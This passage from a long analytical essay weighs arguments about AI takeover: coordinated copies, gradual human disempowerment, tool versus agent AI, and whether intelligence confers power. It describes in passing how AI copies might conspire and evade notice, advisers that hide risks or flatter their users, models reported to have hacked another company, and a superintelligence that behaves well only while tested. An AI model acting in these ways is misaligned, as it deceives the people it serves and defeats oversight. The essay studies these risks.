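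The physical world would cause a greater delay. Three hundred million researchers could design drugs very quickly, but each drug would still need trials, a factory and a regulator's approval. The first developer might be ahead of its rivals for only a year or two, much less time than many products take to reach the market. Software and financial trading would bring in money sooner.

Karnofsky's picture of one company with spare chips also leaves out international politics. A government that expected a rival to gain such a workforce would have strong reasons to steal the system or sabotage the site. To prevent this, the rival might run its copies in guarded buildings with their own power supply. This competition makes the scenario much harder to predict, but it doesn't clearly make people safer, because such buildings would give the copies something close to the headquarters they would otherwise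 have to acquire in secret.

Copies of one system also share its weaknesses. A trick that fools one will probably fool the others, and a developer can test a single copy in isolation thousands of times. The plan would be hard to keep secret, because if one copy in a million told its user, 300 people would hear of it. But identical copies can predict one another's behaviour, so they might be able to act together with very little communication.

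The copies would depend on data centres that people own, power and repair. Karnofsky grants that people's ability to unplug the servers would make a takeover harder, but he thinks a large population of AIs would find some way round it. He supports this with examples that he calls speculative, and most of them involve human allies, any of whom might reveal the plan. He is more convincing when he says that he expects warning signs, in the form of scattered cases where AI systems cause trouble, but doubts that these would make the whole world stop using AI.

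Karnofsky doubts that rival AI systems would keep one another in check, because the copies might all cooperate. The outcome would then depend on the AIs' numbers and resources compared with people's. But he assumes the cooperation. If systems built by different companies had different goals, some might gain more by reporting a plot than by joining it.

### Counting today's agents

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The workforce Karnofsky describes would be ten thousand times as large.

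However, Karnofsky's number is how many copies a developer could run if it devoted a whole training run's worth of computing to them. Anthropic counted the agents that were running on one platform for one kind of work, so its count doesn't show how many agents its chips could support.

The units differ too, since each of Karnofsky's copies can do a remote worker's whole job, whereas one engineer might start several agents on parts of a single task. Anthropic said that Claude, its AI model, led 26 per cent of its AI research and development, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervised. Claude was not working fully autonomously in any area the company measured. The evaluation organisation METR later reviewed Anthropic's internal data. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes an Anthropic co-founder's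 summary of one of METR's conclusions, which was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

Estimates of capacity are a closer match. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates that OpenAI had enough computing power for tens of millions of "digital workers", though only on a narrow set of tasks. It compares the amount of text AI systems process in a day with the amount a person processes while reading, thinking and writing. A more recent estimate, on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, is that the computer memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, or billions using efficient open ones.

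If these estimates are roughly right, the world will have enough hardware for a workforce nearly as large as Karnofsky's almost a decade before his date. But that hardware would have many different owners, and the agents running on it might still be unable to do a remote worker's whole job. The number of copies therefore seems to be the best-supported part of his argument. It is less certain that each copy would be as capable as a skilled person, and there is much less evidence that the copies would all work together against people.

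### Handing over direction piece by piece

Karnofsky's scenario requires copies of an AI to conspire, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any conspiracy or sudden jump in ability, even if each AI system did what its users asked.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. The systems also need people in order to function, which they think may matter more. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has strong reason not to treat them too badly. Most production is work that people do for other people. In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the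 economy.

If AI replaced most of this work, the dependence would disappear, and deliberate control would weaken too. A strike achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers with software, and a boycott achieves little if the boycotters have no money.

AI would replace people because doing so was profitable. Suppose two building contractors bid for the same factory. One lets software choose the suppliers and schedule the crews, while the other has a manager who reads every order. If the software is good, the first contractor finishes sooner and charges less, so the second must do the same or lose the work. Kulveit and colleagues add that a firm can copy software in moments, while people take years to train, and that employers of people face taxes and safety rules that don't apply to AI. Firms and students would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to take over, leaving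 fewer people able to do the work if anyone later wanted to return it to people.

A similar pressure already exists inside AI companies. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. A company in that position can speed up by reviewing less or by letting software do the reviewing. Software already does most of the monitoring of Anthropic's agents. According to Mint, one automated system checks every action before an agent takes it, and another flags about 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. This is a sensible use of limited human attention, but it also shows how little of the work people can examine themselves.

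Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded mainly by taxes from AI companies to one funded mainly by oil. Oil states depend less on their citizens' taxes, so their citizens have less influence over them. Automated police and soldiers would remove another limit on governments, because human ones can refuse orders.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to protect people from the economy, or the economy to protect them from the state, may only move the problem from one to the other. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. People can then buy food, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The companies that profit from AI can also spend some of their money on influencing the state and public opinion.

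In the milder outcome, people could stay rich but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the severe one, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy until many couldn't afford necessities. *Gradual Disempowerment* supports both possibilities with reasoning and historical comparisons, but the severe outcome would require many steps to go wrong without being corrected.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. This differs from the danger of a superintelligence using people as instruments, because an economy that drifts away from human interests may not be serving anyone's goal. People also become less useful as the process continues, so the harm to them comes mainly from no longer being needed.

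### Whether people could take control back

Delegation can be reversed, at least in principle. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that gradual scenarios show society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He says they include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the process. People who feared losing their jobs or their vote would organise, and governments might change course. Borrowing from the historian Alex Roland, he says technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

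This is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask why people wouldn't notice the process and stop it. They answer that firms and states that held back would lose to those that didn't, and that people's means of resisting would weaken as AI spread. But they assume competitive pressure would usually overcome resistance, and Jedlička is right that past conflicts over technology don't justify such confidence. His own view isn't very reassuring either, because he expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives.

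Events in 2026 give some support to both sides. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked into another company, and that several heads of AI companies called for slower development. President Trump rejected the idea of new rules. In November, according to ETV Bharat, METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. So opposition can stop particular projects for a while, but it had not slowed development at Anthropic.

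A reversal also gets harder with time. A contractor that hands its purchasing to software can take it back within a week if the old buyers still work there. Ten years later, it would have to find and train new buyers while its competitors kept using software. A law that made every contractor do the same would remove that disadvantage against domestic competitors, but not against foreign ones.

### Willing servants

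The biophysicist Gregory Stock offers a version in which people remain useful. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (2026), an extract from his book *Generation AI and the Transformation of Human Being*, he imagines a "middling AI" wondering what to do about humanity. Exterminating people would be wasteful, and openly enslaving them might provoke a revolt. It would be better to let them believe the AI was serving them. They could then build power stations and chip factories, install cameras everywhere, put AI in charge of their weapons and mine rare earths, a job too messy for robots.

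Stock argues that people are already doing these things. Countries spend trillions of dollars on them, and talented engineers neglect their families to make AI more powerful. An AI that wanted servants would have no reason to enslave people who already work for it willingly and for little in return. It would also have little reason to fight them for territory, since he thinks machines would do better in the cold vacuum of space than on a wet planet. Stock does not believe in the doomsday scenarios he discusses.

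His observation usefully corrects stories in which an AI must trick or threaten people into building its equipment. If a system makes money for its owners, they may build it a power station without being asked. But the same building work would take place if no AI had any goals, because investors pay for data centres in the expectation of profit, and engineers work late for pay, ambition or interest. Making AI more powerful is therefore different from serving its goals. If the investors stopped expecting a profit, they could stop building, whatever an AI might prefer.

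Stock also describes how an AI could get rid of people if it ever wanted to. It would spend a century helping them run transport, commerce, factories and power supplies through AI, then switch itself off without warning. The plan requires patience and a motive, but very little cleverness at the end. It depends on people having lost the ability to manage without the system, and that same loss would make gradual delegation hard to reverse.

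### Software that manages people

In some ordinary jobs, software already directs workers. A ride-hailing app chooses which driver to offer a trip, sets the fare, tracks the route and collects the passenger's rating. Drivers whose ratings fall too low can lose access to the app and with it their income. Programs that direct warehouse workers can also measure their speed. Researchers call this algorithmic management.

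The software can manage people this way while far below human level. This supports the reach premise, since it shows that large numbers of people will take routine orders from a program with no foreman in between. It also suggests limits, because the tasks are short, standard and easy to measure, and laying a factory's foundations is harder to supervise through a phone. Workers can also resist, for instance by logging off together until the app raises the fare.

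A manager's software still serves the manager. The ride-hailing company decides how the app should balance fares against waiting times, and it can change the rules overnight. The app and the drivers who obey it are therefore both instruments of the company, so this arrangement doesn't support the agency premise.

The manager's control becomes less secure as she relies more on the software's judgement. Suppose she tells it to cut costs, and it recommends closing a depot for reasons she can't follow. She can refuse, but if its advice is usually good, refusing will often cost the firm money. After a few years she may approve everything it recommends, and her control will be mostly formal. Even then, the software has not necessarily gained anything, since it may have no aim beyond the target she gave it. In that case, a poorly chosen target is a more immediate danger than a hidden plan.

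### Sufficient without being necessary

If Karnofsky is right, superintelligence may be sufficient for an AI takeover, given the other premises, but not necessary. His argument replaces the premise about superior capability with one about many AI copies working together. The copies would still need agency and reach, and they would need human allies until they had secure equipment of their own. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible would therefore still have to answer his argument.

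The gradual argument depends on delegation being profitable and hard to reverse, not on AI capability or agency. Its conclusion is therefore weaker. It concludes that people could lose control of the institutions they live under, whether or not any AI was using people. Evidence that firms are handing decisions to software supports that conclusion, but it is much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would make people its instruments.

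Even in Karnofsky's scenario, AI might not stay at the human level for long. *Counting AGIs*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of human researchers have driven recent progress in AI. It argues that a similar number of human-level AI workers would substantially speed up progress, though development might stall at around the human level. In a workforce of 300 million, far more than that could work on AI research while most did other things.

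Three hundred million closely coordinated copies might count as a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. If so, Karnofsky would have shown only that no single copy has to be cleverer than a person.

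## The case that people would keep directing it

Yudkowsky's single fast mind and Karnofsky's 300 million copies both pursue goals that their users did not set. Ten years before he described the copies, Karnofsky rejected the agency premise, arguing that developers did not need to build such a system because they could get superhuman answers from software that never acted on those answers. Other writers accept that some AI systems will act by themselves but reject the strength premise, because they expect people with their own good AI to keep those systems in check.

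### Tool AI

Karnofsky made the proposal in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of the organisation that is now MIRI. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the passage on tools, where his main example is Google Maps. The program plans routes far better than he can. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. If he doesn't like the route, he can change the settings and look at another. The program isn't built to get him to go anywhere, so tricking him would serve no purpose.

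In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then displays that action, its likely effects and some alternatives, while the agent carries the action out. Programmers who can separate the calculation from the action can choose which kind of system they want. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have listed candidate answers with a score for each. Karnofsky thought practically all software could run as a tool and usually did, so he expected the same of AGI.

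*Tools versus agents* illustrates the proposal with an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI finds two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases and make everybody young. If the killing plan scored higher, an agent would carry it out, while a tool would only print it for a person to read and possibly reject.

Karnofsky also considered how a tool might turn into an agent. It might need more data, and collecting data is a kind of action. He suggested that the tool could instead request the data and explain why, and that people could stop reviewing particular kinds of request once they had seen them work well. The tool might also help to improve its own design, but that process could run for a set number of rounds and then stop, leaving a better tool.

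Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, reviewed a draft of the critique. According to Karnofsky, Muehlhauser said the institute had not given a clear written answer to the point about tools, though he seems to have thought the point was wrong.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky argued that showing someone a plan is much harder than it sounds. A general-purpose tool would have to work out what the user wants, predict the effects of possible actions, find a good plan and explain it. Having a person decide whether to carry out the plan does not make any of these steps reliable.

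Finding the plan is difficult because no program can check every possible plan. The result depends partly on what the user wants and partly on which plans the program can easily generate. Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took about 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. Unlike a route planner, a tool that outdid people on problems like this would have to do original research and write its own programs before answering.

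Explaining the plan causes a different problem. Suppose the tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. Nobody can confirm by reading the sequence that the protein will fold as predicted. If the developers respond by rewarding explanations that users understand and accept, the tool will choose its words partly for their effect on the user. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells him he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself. The system counts this as a success because the disease is gone and the cure cost nothing.

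Users have more protection than these examples suggest, because they can test what they don't understand. A laboratory can make the protein and try it on cells without knowing why it should work. But testing works best when harm appears quickly and on a small scale, so it would do less to protect a government that asked for a thirty-year economic plan.

Karnofsky replied in the comments with a procedure for making a tool out of AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an ideal agent. The program would calculate AIXI's best policy, print it by a fixed, goalless method, and answer questions about the policy's effects, but it would contain no instructions for carrying the policy out. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, carry the policy out by other means, and repeat this until they trusted the results. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts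 only what its sensors will register. He argued that nobody could tell what its internal models represented, so its users could not direct it towards anything in the outside world.

That is a serious objection to using AIXI. It applies less clearly to today's language models, which answer questions about the outside world in ordinary words, though their explanations may not describe how they reached their answers. Yudkowsky wrote in a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that he did not completely deny that tools might be safer. He did deny that calling a system a tool made it much easier to design safely.

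Karnofsky had suspected that the distinction between tools and agents explained why so few AI experts seemed worried. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016), a post for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, he wrote that after getting to know the field better, he no longer assumed the experts had strong reasons for their lack of concern. This removes one reason for trusting the tool proposal, but it doesn't show that the proposal would fail.

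### Superintelligence as many services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, extended the idea from a single tool to a collection of AI services. One service in his model is developing new services, so the collection can eventually cover any task people want done. It would have all the abilities of a superintelligence without being a single mind with plans for the world.

His simplest example is translation. A translation system with extensive knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry would produce better translations, but it would still only turn one text into another. Using computing power for anything else would make it slower or more expensive, so developers who selected for quality and efficiency would tend to remove such behaviour. More powerful optimisation can therefore make a system keep to its task more closely.

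Drexler applies the same reasoning to AI research, which consists of many separate tasks, such as designing chips, inventing training methods and building tests. Software can take over these tasks one by one, and progress could become extremely fast without any system modifying itself. Good, by contrast, had imagined a machine that designed a better machine, and later writers often pictured an agent rewriting itself. In Drexler's account, the research could produce superintelligent agents but wouldn't need them.

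People could stay in charge of this process without slowing it down much. Drexler distinguishes three human roles: participation (doing some of the work), guidance (setting objectives and judging results), and monitoring (watching for trouble and stepping in). Participation can hold up the work, but guidance and monitoring can go on alongside it. He is writing about basic research. Products that affect the outside world would need much more human involvement, which he regards as part of making something people want.

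Instrumental convergence also applies less widely in this model, because a service that must finish a fixed job with fixed resources by a fixed time would usually do it worse if it also tried to gain power. But Drexler adds that the human organisations using these services might pursue power eagerly. A government with superhuman planning and persuasion services could use its citizens as instruments even if none of its software had any goals. Building AI this way would therefore make it less likely to use people for its own ends, but would give much less protection against people using AI against one another.

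Translation is an unusually well-defined job, though. Building a factory takes hundreds of services, and somebody has to decide what to do when the steel arrives late. A firm could save money by giving that work to a coordinating service, which might run for two years, hire contractors and revise its plans many times. Drexler's model allows for agents that stick to a task, so a coordinator would be consistent with it. But this job has much looser limits than translating a page, which leaves more room for actions the client never considered.

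### Advice that steers its user

A service that only gives advice could still manipulate its clients. Drexler argues that whether it does depends on how developers score the advice. Suppose a client accepts a piece of advice with probability *p*, gains a value *V* by following it, and gains nothing otherwise. If developers train the system to get results, it will maximise *p* × *V*. Say a plan is worth 100 and has a 30 per cent chance of acceptance when the system describes its risks honestly. If hiding the risks raises that chance to 90 per cent, the expected result rises from 30 to 90, so training favours hiding them.

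Developers could instead score the advice only by what would happen if the client followed it. Both descriptions of the plan then score 100, and the system gains nothing by hiding the risks. It can offer several options with their drawbacks and dangers and leave the choice to the client.

This removes one incentive to deceive, but companies have another. They can easily measure whether customers like the advice and come back. Drexler warns that competition may favour systems whose advice is appealing, even when it is harmful. Users demanded GPT-4o back, which shows that a flattering system can be popular. An adviser can push its users in some direction without having any agency, simply because the developer kept the versions that sold best. This would weaken people's control without giving control to the AI.

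A commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* points out that people who followed a tool's clever plan without understanding it might unknowingly take over the world. The commenter thinks a system that could only give advice would need somewhat more intelligence to bring this about, though how much more is unclear. Each instruction would have to look reasonable to the person carrying it out, and some people would refuse.

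### People with the best tools

People would still have their tools in a world with superintelligent agents. Katja Grace argued in 2022, in the counterarguments published by AI Impacts, that an AI agent should be compared with people who have the best available tool AI, not with people working unaided. An agent that made pictures in late 2022 would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of 2022, who could use an image generator. If people keep getting tool versions of each new ability, the gap between them and agents may never become very large.

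The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They count tools as part of human ability, because technology is the main reason people today can do far more than their ancestors. On this view, AI under human control makes people more capable, and comparing a machine with an unaided human brain is misleading. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and supervising AI systems. They would rely on audits, limits on AI's access to other systems, and fail-safes, as engineers do with other dangerous machinery.

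The comparison assumes that the tools work for the people who hold them. Fraud-detection software, for example, helps a bank only if the bank can rely on its warnings. If a hostile system had corrupted the software, the bank might be better off without it.

Grace lists three possible advantages of an agent over a person with a tool:

- There may be no equivalent tool. This would happen if developers could not train a system to be good enough at some task without producing an agent. The advantage would matter for exactly those tasks, whether they were fast or slow, and people would have to use an agent or go without.
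- An agent can keep its final goal in view at every step, whereas a tool that handles one part of a job doesn't know what the whole job is for. This probably matters most for long jobs with many connected parts. For example, a tool that designs the cheapest wall for a factory may not know that the wall must later support a crane.
- A person uses her own mental abilities more smoothly than she uses a tool, and an agent has the tool's abilities built in. This matters most for brief, fast and unimportant tasks. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries than someone who would have to take out a calculator, but for a large investment anyone can take the time to use one.

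Grace is unsure whether the missing tools or the agent's view of its goal will matter much. She predicts that agents' smoother use of their abilities would give them a substantial advantage in rapid dealings with people and in fast-changing strategic situations. People using tool AI might still do most large, one-off tasks, including advanced science.

### A slow decision and a fast contest

Suppose a company will take six months to decide whether to build a factory. An agent could finish the analysis in an hour. A manager using a tool needs three days, because she has to write her questions, read the answers, notice what she left out and ask again. Those three days are less than 2 per cent of the six months, and the bank and the planning office can do their own work in the meantime. She can also ask a competing tool to look for mistakes. If her tool's analysis is as good as the agent's,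 the company loses almost nothing by leaving the decision to her.

Suppose hostile software tries a new way to break into a company's computers every two seconds. A defensive agent can respond at once. A technician who needs twenty seconds to read and approve each countermeasure will be ten attempts behind by the time he approves the first one. A better tool would suggest better countermeasures, but he would take just as long to read them. The company therefore has a strong reason to let the agent act without asking him.

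Drexler similarly distinguishes tactical from strategic decisions. Speed is vital in missile defence and high-frequency trading, so competition pushes people to let software decide. For long-term strategy, quality matters more than speed, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. People can also take their time settling on a strategy that allows fast responses. The United States, for example, has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, and that strategy provides for very rapid retaliation. In the same way, the company could take weeks to decide what its defensive agent may do, then let it act within those limits.

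But an opponent can influence how fast a contest moves. A hostile system would have little reason to give the manager six months. It might make her an offer that expires in an hour, or attack while her best staff are asleep. Slow decisions can also depend on fast ones. If the factory is profitable only at certain electricity prices, and trading software sets those prices, the manager's careful choice is partly a response to decisions that no person reviewed.

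Grace argues that a smaller gap in ability between a superintelligence and people with tools would put less pressure on people to hand over power, so they would lose control more slowly and could counteract the loss more easily. A government might, for instance, subsidise human involvement or put AI systems at a disadvantage in the economy. This is a weaker claim than denying the strength premise. Grace does not claim that people with tools would beat a superintelligence, and a system might still greatly surpass people with their best tools.

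### Why developers build agents anyway

The tool proposal also faces commercial pressure. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools and would outcompete them commercially. An agent can act without waiting for a person. It can also choose which data to look at, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem, so it can learn more than a system that passively receives its inputs. If he is right, a developer who gave up agents would also give up some of the ability they were building the system for.

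Yudkowsky had already disputed Karnofsky's claim that software naturally works by making suggestions. Computers move data around in memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without asking permission. Factory robots do not tell workers how to move their arms. He argued that people notice the software that talks to them, but most software acts without human advice because getting it would be more trouble than it was worth.

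A tool can become an agent through a series of sensible decisions about what no longer needs checking. A systems administrator commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* says he first writes a program that answers a question, and once it answers reliably, he lets it act with as little human input as possible. Learning to do this without the program causing damage took him long experience and many mistakes, and the programs still surprise him. Karnofsky had suggested much the same for his own tool, whose users could gradually stop reviewing its requests for data.

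Some people told Karnofsky that developers would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that a developer reckless enough to do that would not slow down to apply a theory of safe goals either, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Such measures would be easier to enforce while only large companies could build agents, but another commenter on his critique imagines a time when any student can buy enough computing power for a couple of hundred dollars.

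But commercial pressure doesn't favour unlimited agency. Grace describes a range of agency that runs from a thermostat, through a system that also opens and closes the windows, to one that would buy research and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Customers want a system that takes some initiative, but not one whose side effects harm them more than its work helps them. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. She adds that companies would probably still choose more agency than is good for society, because other people would suffer some of the harm.

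Distrust is another reason for customers to avoid agents. If an agent and a person with a tool do equally good work, but nobody can verify what the agent is aiming at, the person is the safer choice. This counts against agents wherever mistakes are serious, though a large enough performance advantage could outweigh it.

### Whether tools could hold agents in check

If developers do build dangerous agents, people might use their tools to restrain those agents. Drexler accepts that the AI services he describes could be used to build a superintelligent agent. But he expects the services to come first, so the agent would arrive in a world that already had superhuman advice and security.

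Drexler supports this by distinguishing superpowers from "supercapabilities", which bears directly on the strength premise. In Bostrom's usage, a system has a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation at some strategic task. A supercapability is an ability that is merely enormous by present standards. A superintelligence would have supercapabilities, but whether it also had superpowers would depend on what everyone else had. For example, a brilliant hacker is much less dangerous when equally brilliant software has spent years looking for the same flaws.

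Drexler's defence would begin before any hostile agent existed. Superhuman systems would compete to design attacks and defences, and people would then set up security services with far more resources than an attacker could gather. These services would watch for physical threats and act against them, so they would not need to know what an attacker wanted. Drexler presents this as something a well-prepared world could do and sets aside the political questions, which are considerable. Governments would have to pay for the defences, allow a great deal of surveillance, and trust that nobody would turn such powerful services against them.

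The defences might also contain agents of their own. If training for very high ability tends to produce goals that developers didn't intend, as in Grace's case of the missing tool, then a security service could be an agent that looks like a tool. Drexler's answer is to have many different systems check one another's work, because collusion between them would be fragile. This defence depends on the systems being different, so services that all came from one model would offer much less protection.

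### The systems in use in 2026

AI companies now sell tools and agents that run on the same models. A language model in a chat window answers a question and stops. Software can also run the commands the model writes and feed it the results, so that it works through a job in many steps. Something close to Karnofsky's tool therefore exists, but turning it into an agent takes little extra work.

Anthropic reported that Claude, acting as an agent, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August. This counts against Karnofsky's expectation that advanced AI would work mainly as a tool. It also fits poorly with Grace's prediction that people with tools would do most advanced science, although Claude did not lead the other 74 per cent. Research projects are slow, but much of the daily work consists of small steps such as writing code and reading error messages. An agent that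 does hundreds of these without waiting for a person gains the advantage Grace described for brief tasks.

Drexler's model fares better in some respects. Software has taken over AI research piece by piece, as he expected, and people still set the objectives. But one general model does many of the jobs he thought would go to specialised services. The figure also gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, since people have moved from doing the work towards supervising it. It is little evidence for or against their forecast of slow adoption, because AI developers are likely to use AI long before hospitals or planning offices do.

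The 26 per cent figure is not evidence for the agency premise. Anthropic's staff chose the tasks, and a system can choose its own steps for hours with no purpose beyond the one it was given. The OpenAI models that hacked into another company are more relevant, because their actions show that agents can take harmful steps their developer did not want. That is agency in the limited sense of the assistant that bribes an official, but it doesn't establish that the models had a lasting goal of their own.

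The figure reveals even less about control. "Supervised" could describe an engineer who reads every line of code or one who looks only at the final result. In Drexler's terms, Anthropic's staff participate less in the tasks Claude leads, and their control rests more on guidance and monitoring. Software does most of that monitoring, and Drexler would not object to using AI to check AI. But people stay in charge only if the checks catch what matters, and the share of tasks that Claude leads doesn't measure how often the checks fail.

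A better test would be to have agents attempt forbidden actions and count how many the supervisors miss. Even a good result would apply mainly to systems about as capable as the ones tested. A superintelligence might recognise the test and behave well until it was over.

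## The objection that greater intelligence is not greater power

Drexler and Grace would give people better tools to protect themselves from a superintelligence. Other sceptics doubt that people would need so much protection, because outthinking people is not the same as controlling them. Some say the claim that a superintelligence would use people is true only because its defenders define superintelligence as something that gets its way, which would make the claim uninformative about AI. Others treat it as a claim about the world and think it is false, because skill at cognitive tasks gives much less control over people than a takeover would need. Critics often make both complaints, but they can't both be right about the same definition, since a claim that is true by definition can't also be false.

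### Whether the definition contains the conclusion

The charge of circularity often starts with the comparison between people and gorillas. In a 2015 interview with NPR, Bostrom said that people have power over other animals because of their intelligence, and that machines more intelligent than people could be very powerful relative to people. His example was gorillas, whose fate depends on what people do. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus, replies that the example depicts helplessness without identifying which of a machine's abilities would make people helpless. The writer thinks the comparison hides several steps that each need their own evidence: from being better at some tasks to being "smarter", from being smarter to choosing its own future, and from there to human extinction.

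Written out, the circular version of the argument is very short:

1. A superintelligence greatly exceeds people in every domain.
2. Persuasion, strategy and winning conflicts are domains.
3. Therefore a superintelligence would persuade, outmanoeuvre and defeat people.

A reader can reach the third line without knowing anything about AI or people. MIRI's definition, which covers military and economic capacity, comes close to allowing this. Bostrom's 1998 definition does not, although it includes social skills, because great skill at persuasion doesn't guarantee success with any particular person. For example, the best estate agent in the world can't sell a house to someone with no money. Amodei's definition of powerful AI lists biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing, followed by "etc.", but doesn't mention persuasion or strategy. His claim that such a system would have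 a fairly good shot at taking over the world could therefore turn out to be false.

Definitions of intelligence also differ in how far they assume that greater intelligence means greater power. Notes from the Circus contrasts several. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and a very quick learner might have no power. Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses the word roughly for skill at finding means to an end. That is closer to power, but a system can find only the means that exist, and it may lack the resources to use them. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Much of that work is selling and managing, which are ways of getting people to do things, so this definition includes more power than Chollet's does.

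Defenders can reply that a conditional claim can be worth making even if it is true by definition. Suppose an engineer tells a town council that a flood higher than every wall would get into the town. This is true by definition, but it shows the council that it should find out how high floods can get. Similarly, if a superintelligence is defined as something that wins conflicts, the dispute is then about whether anyone could build one, rather than what it would do.

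The argument goes wrong if its defenders then rely on evidence for a weaker kind of system. Suppose somebody points to AI's progress in programming and mathematics, concludes that superintelligence is coming, and then says that it would defeat people because superintelligence by definition surpasses them at everything. The meaning of "superintelligence" has shifted from a system that the evidence supports to one that is better than people at everything. The circularity charge is correct mainly as an objection to this shift.

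In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport objects to a similar move. He calls it a "rhetorical sleight-of-hand" to assume a hyper-capable computer and so avoid explaining how anyone would develop it. He writes that he will worry about paddocks for a Tyrannosaurus when somebody convinces him that cloning dinosaurs is close. He doubts that superintelligence is likely, but he does not deny that it would be dangerous. His evidence, that the best coding models struggled with anything beyond simple demonstrations, is out of date.

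Few disagreements in public debate seem to be about definitions. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared optimists about existential risk from AI with pessimists. They looked for root disagreements, those that would remain if the others were settled. On average, 40.1 per cent of these were about what causes what, 25.7 per cent about forecasts, 19.0 per cent about current facts and 11.1 per cent about values, which leaves about 4 per cent for definitions. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether good AI systems could make failures recoverable.

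This suggests that most speakers are arguing about the world, but it doesn't show that the argument isn't circular. If both sides accepted a definition that contained the conclusion, they would not disagree about the definition, and the method would have nothing to count. The speakers also left about 40 per cent of their definitional premises unstated, so the models had to infer them.

### Cats, emus and a roommate

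The web developer Maciej Cegłowski makes both complaints in a 2016 talk, also called *Superintelligence*, published on his website Idle Words. He says that nobody can define intelligence except by pointing to people, so nobody knows whether it is a quantity that a machine could keep increasing. He adds that human-level intelligence may be a trade-off, and that a much smarter mind might fall into despair or spend its time in contemplation.

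He begins the talk with the physicists who checked in 1945 whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. They trusted their answer because they had a fairly good understanding of the laws of nuclear reactions. No comparable laws relate intelligence to power, so people on both sides argue from examples.

Cegłowski's best-known example is Stephen Hawking's cat. Hawking could model the cat's behaviour and learn everything about cats, but he could not talk it into its carrier if it didn't want to go. Cegłowski anticipates the complaint that he is exploiting Hawking's disability, and replies that an AI would also start without a body and would have to talk to people to get what it wanted. He then replaces Hawking with Einstein, whom he describes as burly. He says that Einstein would have had to use force rather than intelligence, and that the cat might have put up a good fight.

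Cat owners do usually get the cat to the vet. Hawking could have asked an assistant to lift the cat, and a superintelligence would likewise ask people for help if the argument about hands is right. A cat is also a poor stand-in for a person, because nobody can pay it or explain to it what the carrier is for. Cegłowski replies that if the gap in intelligence is large enough, a machine might be no better at thinking like a human than people are at thinking like cats. This is possible, but AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and people have nothing similar from cats. Experiments in which AI systems try to persuade people are much better evidence than the comparison with cats.

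His example of the emus is a bigger problem for the strength premise. In the 1930s the Australian army went after emus with machine guns mounted on trucks. The birds scattered and avoided pitched battles, and the army failed. So the more intelligent side can lose a contest even when it has far better weapons and is working as a group. But the emus gained no control over Australia by surviving. A superintelligence that needed a workforce would also want more from people than the army wanted from the emus. It would need them to turn up and do the job properly, so people who scattered would be useless to it even if it could hunt them down.

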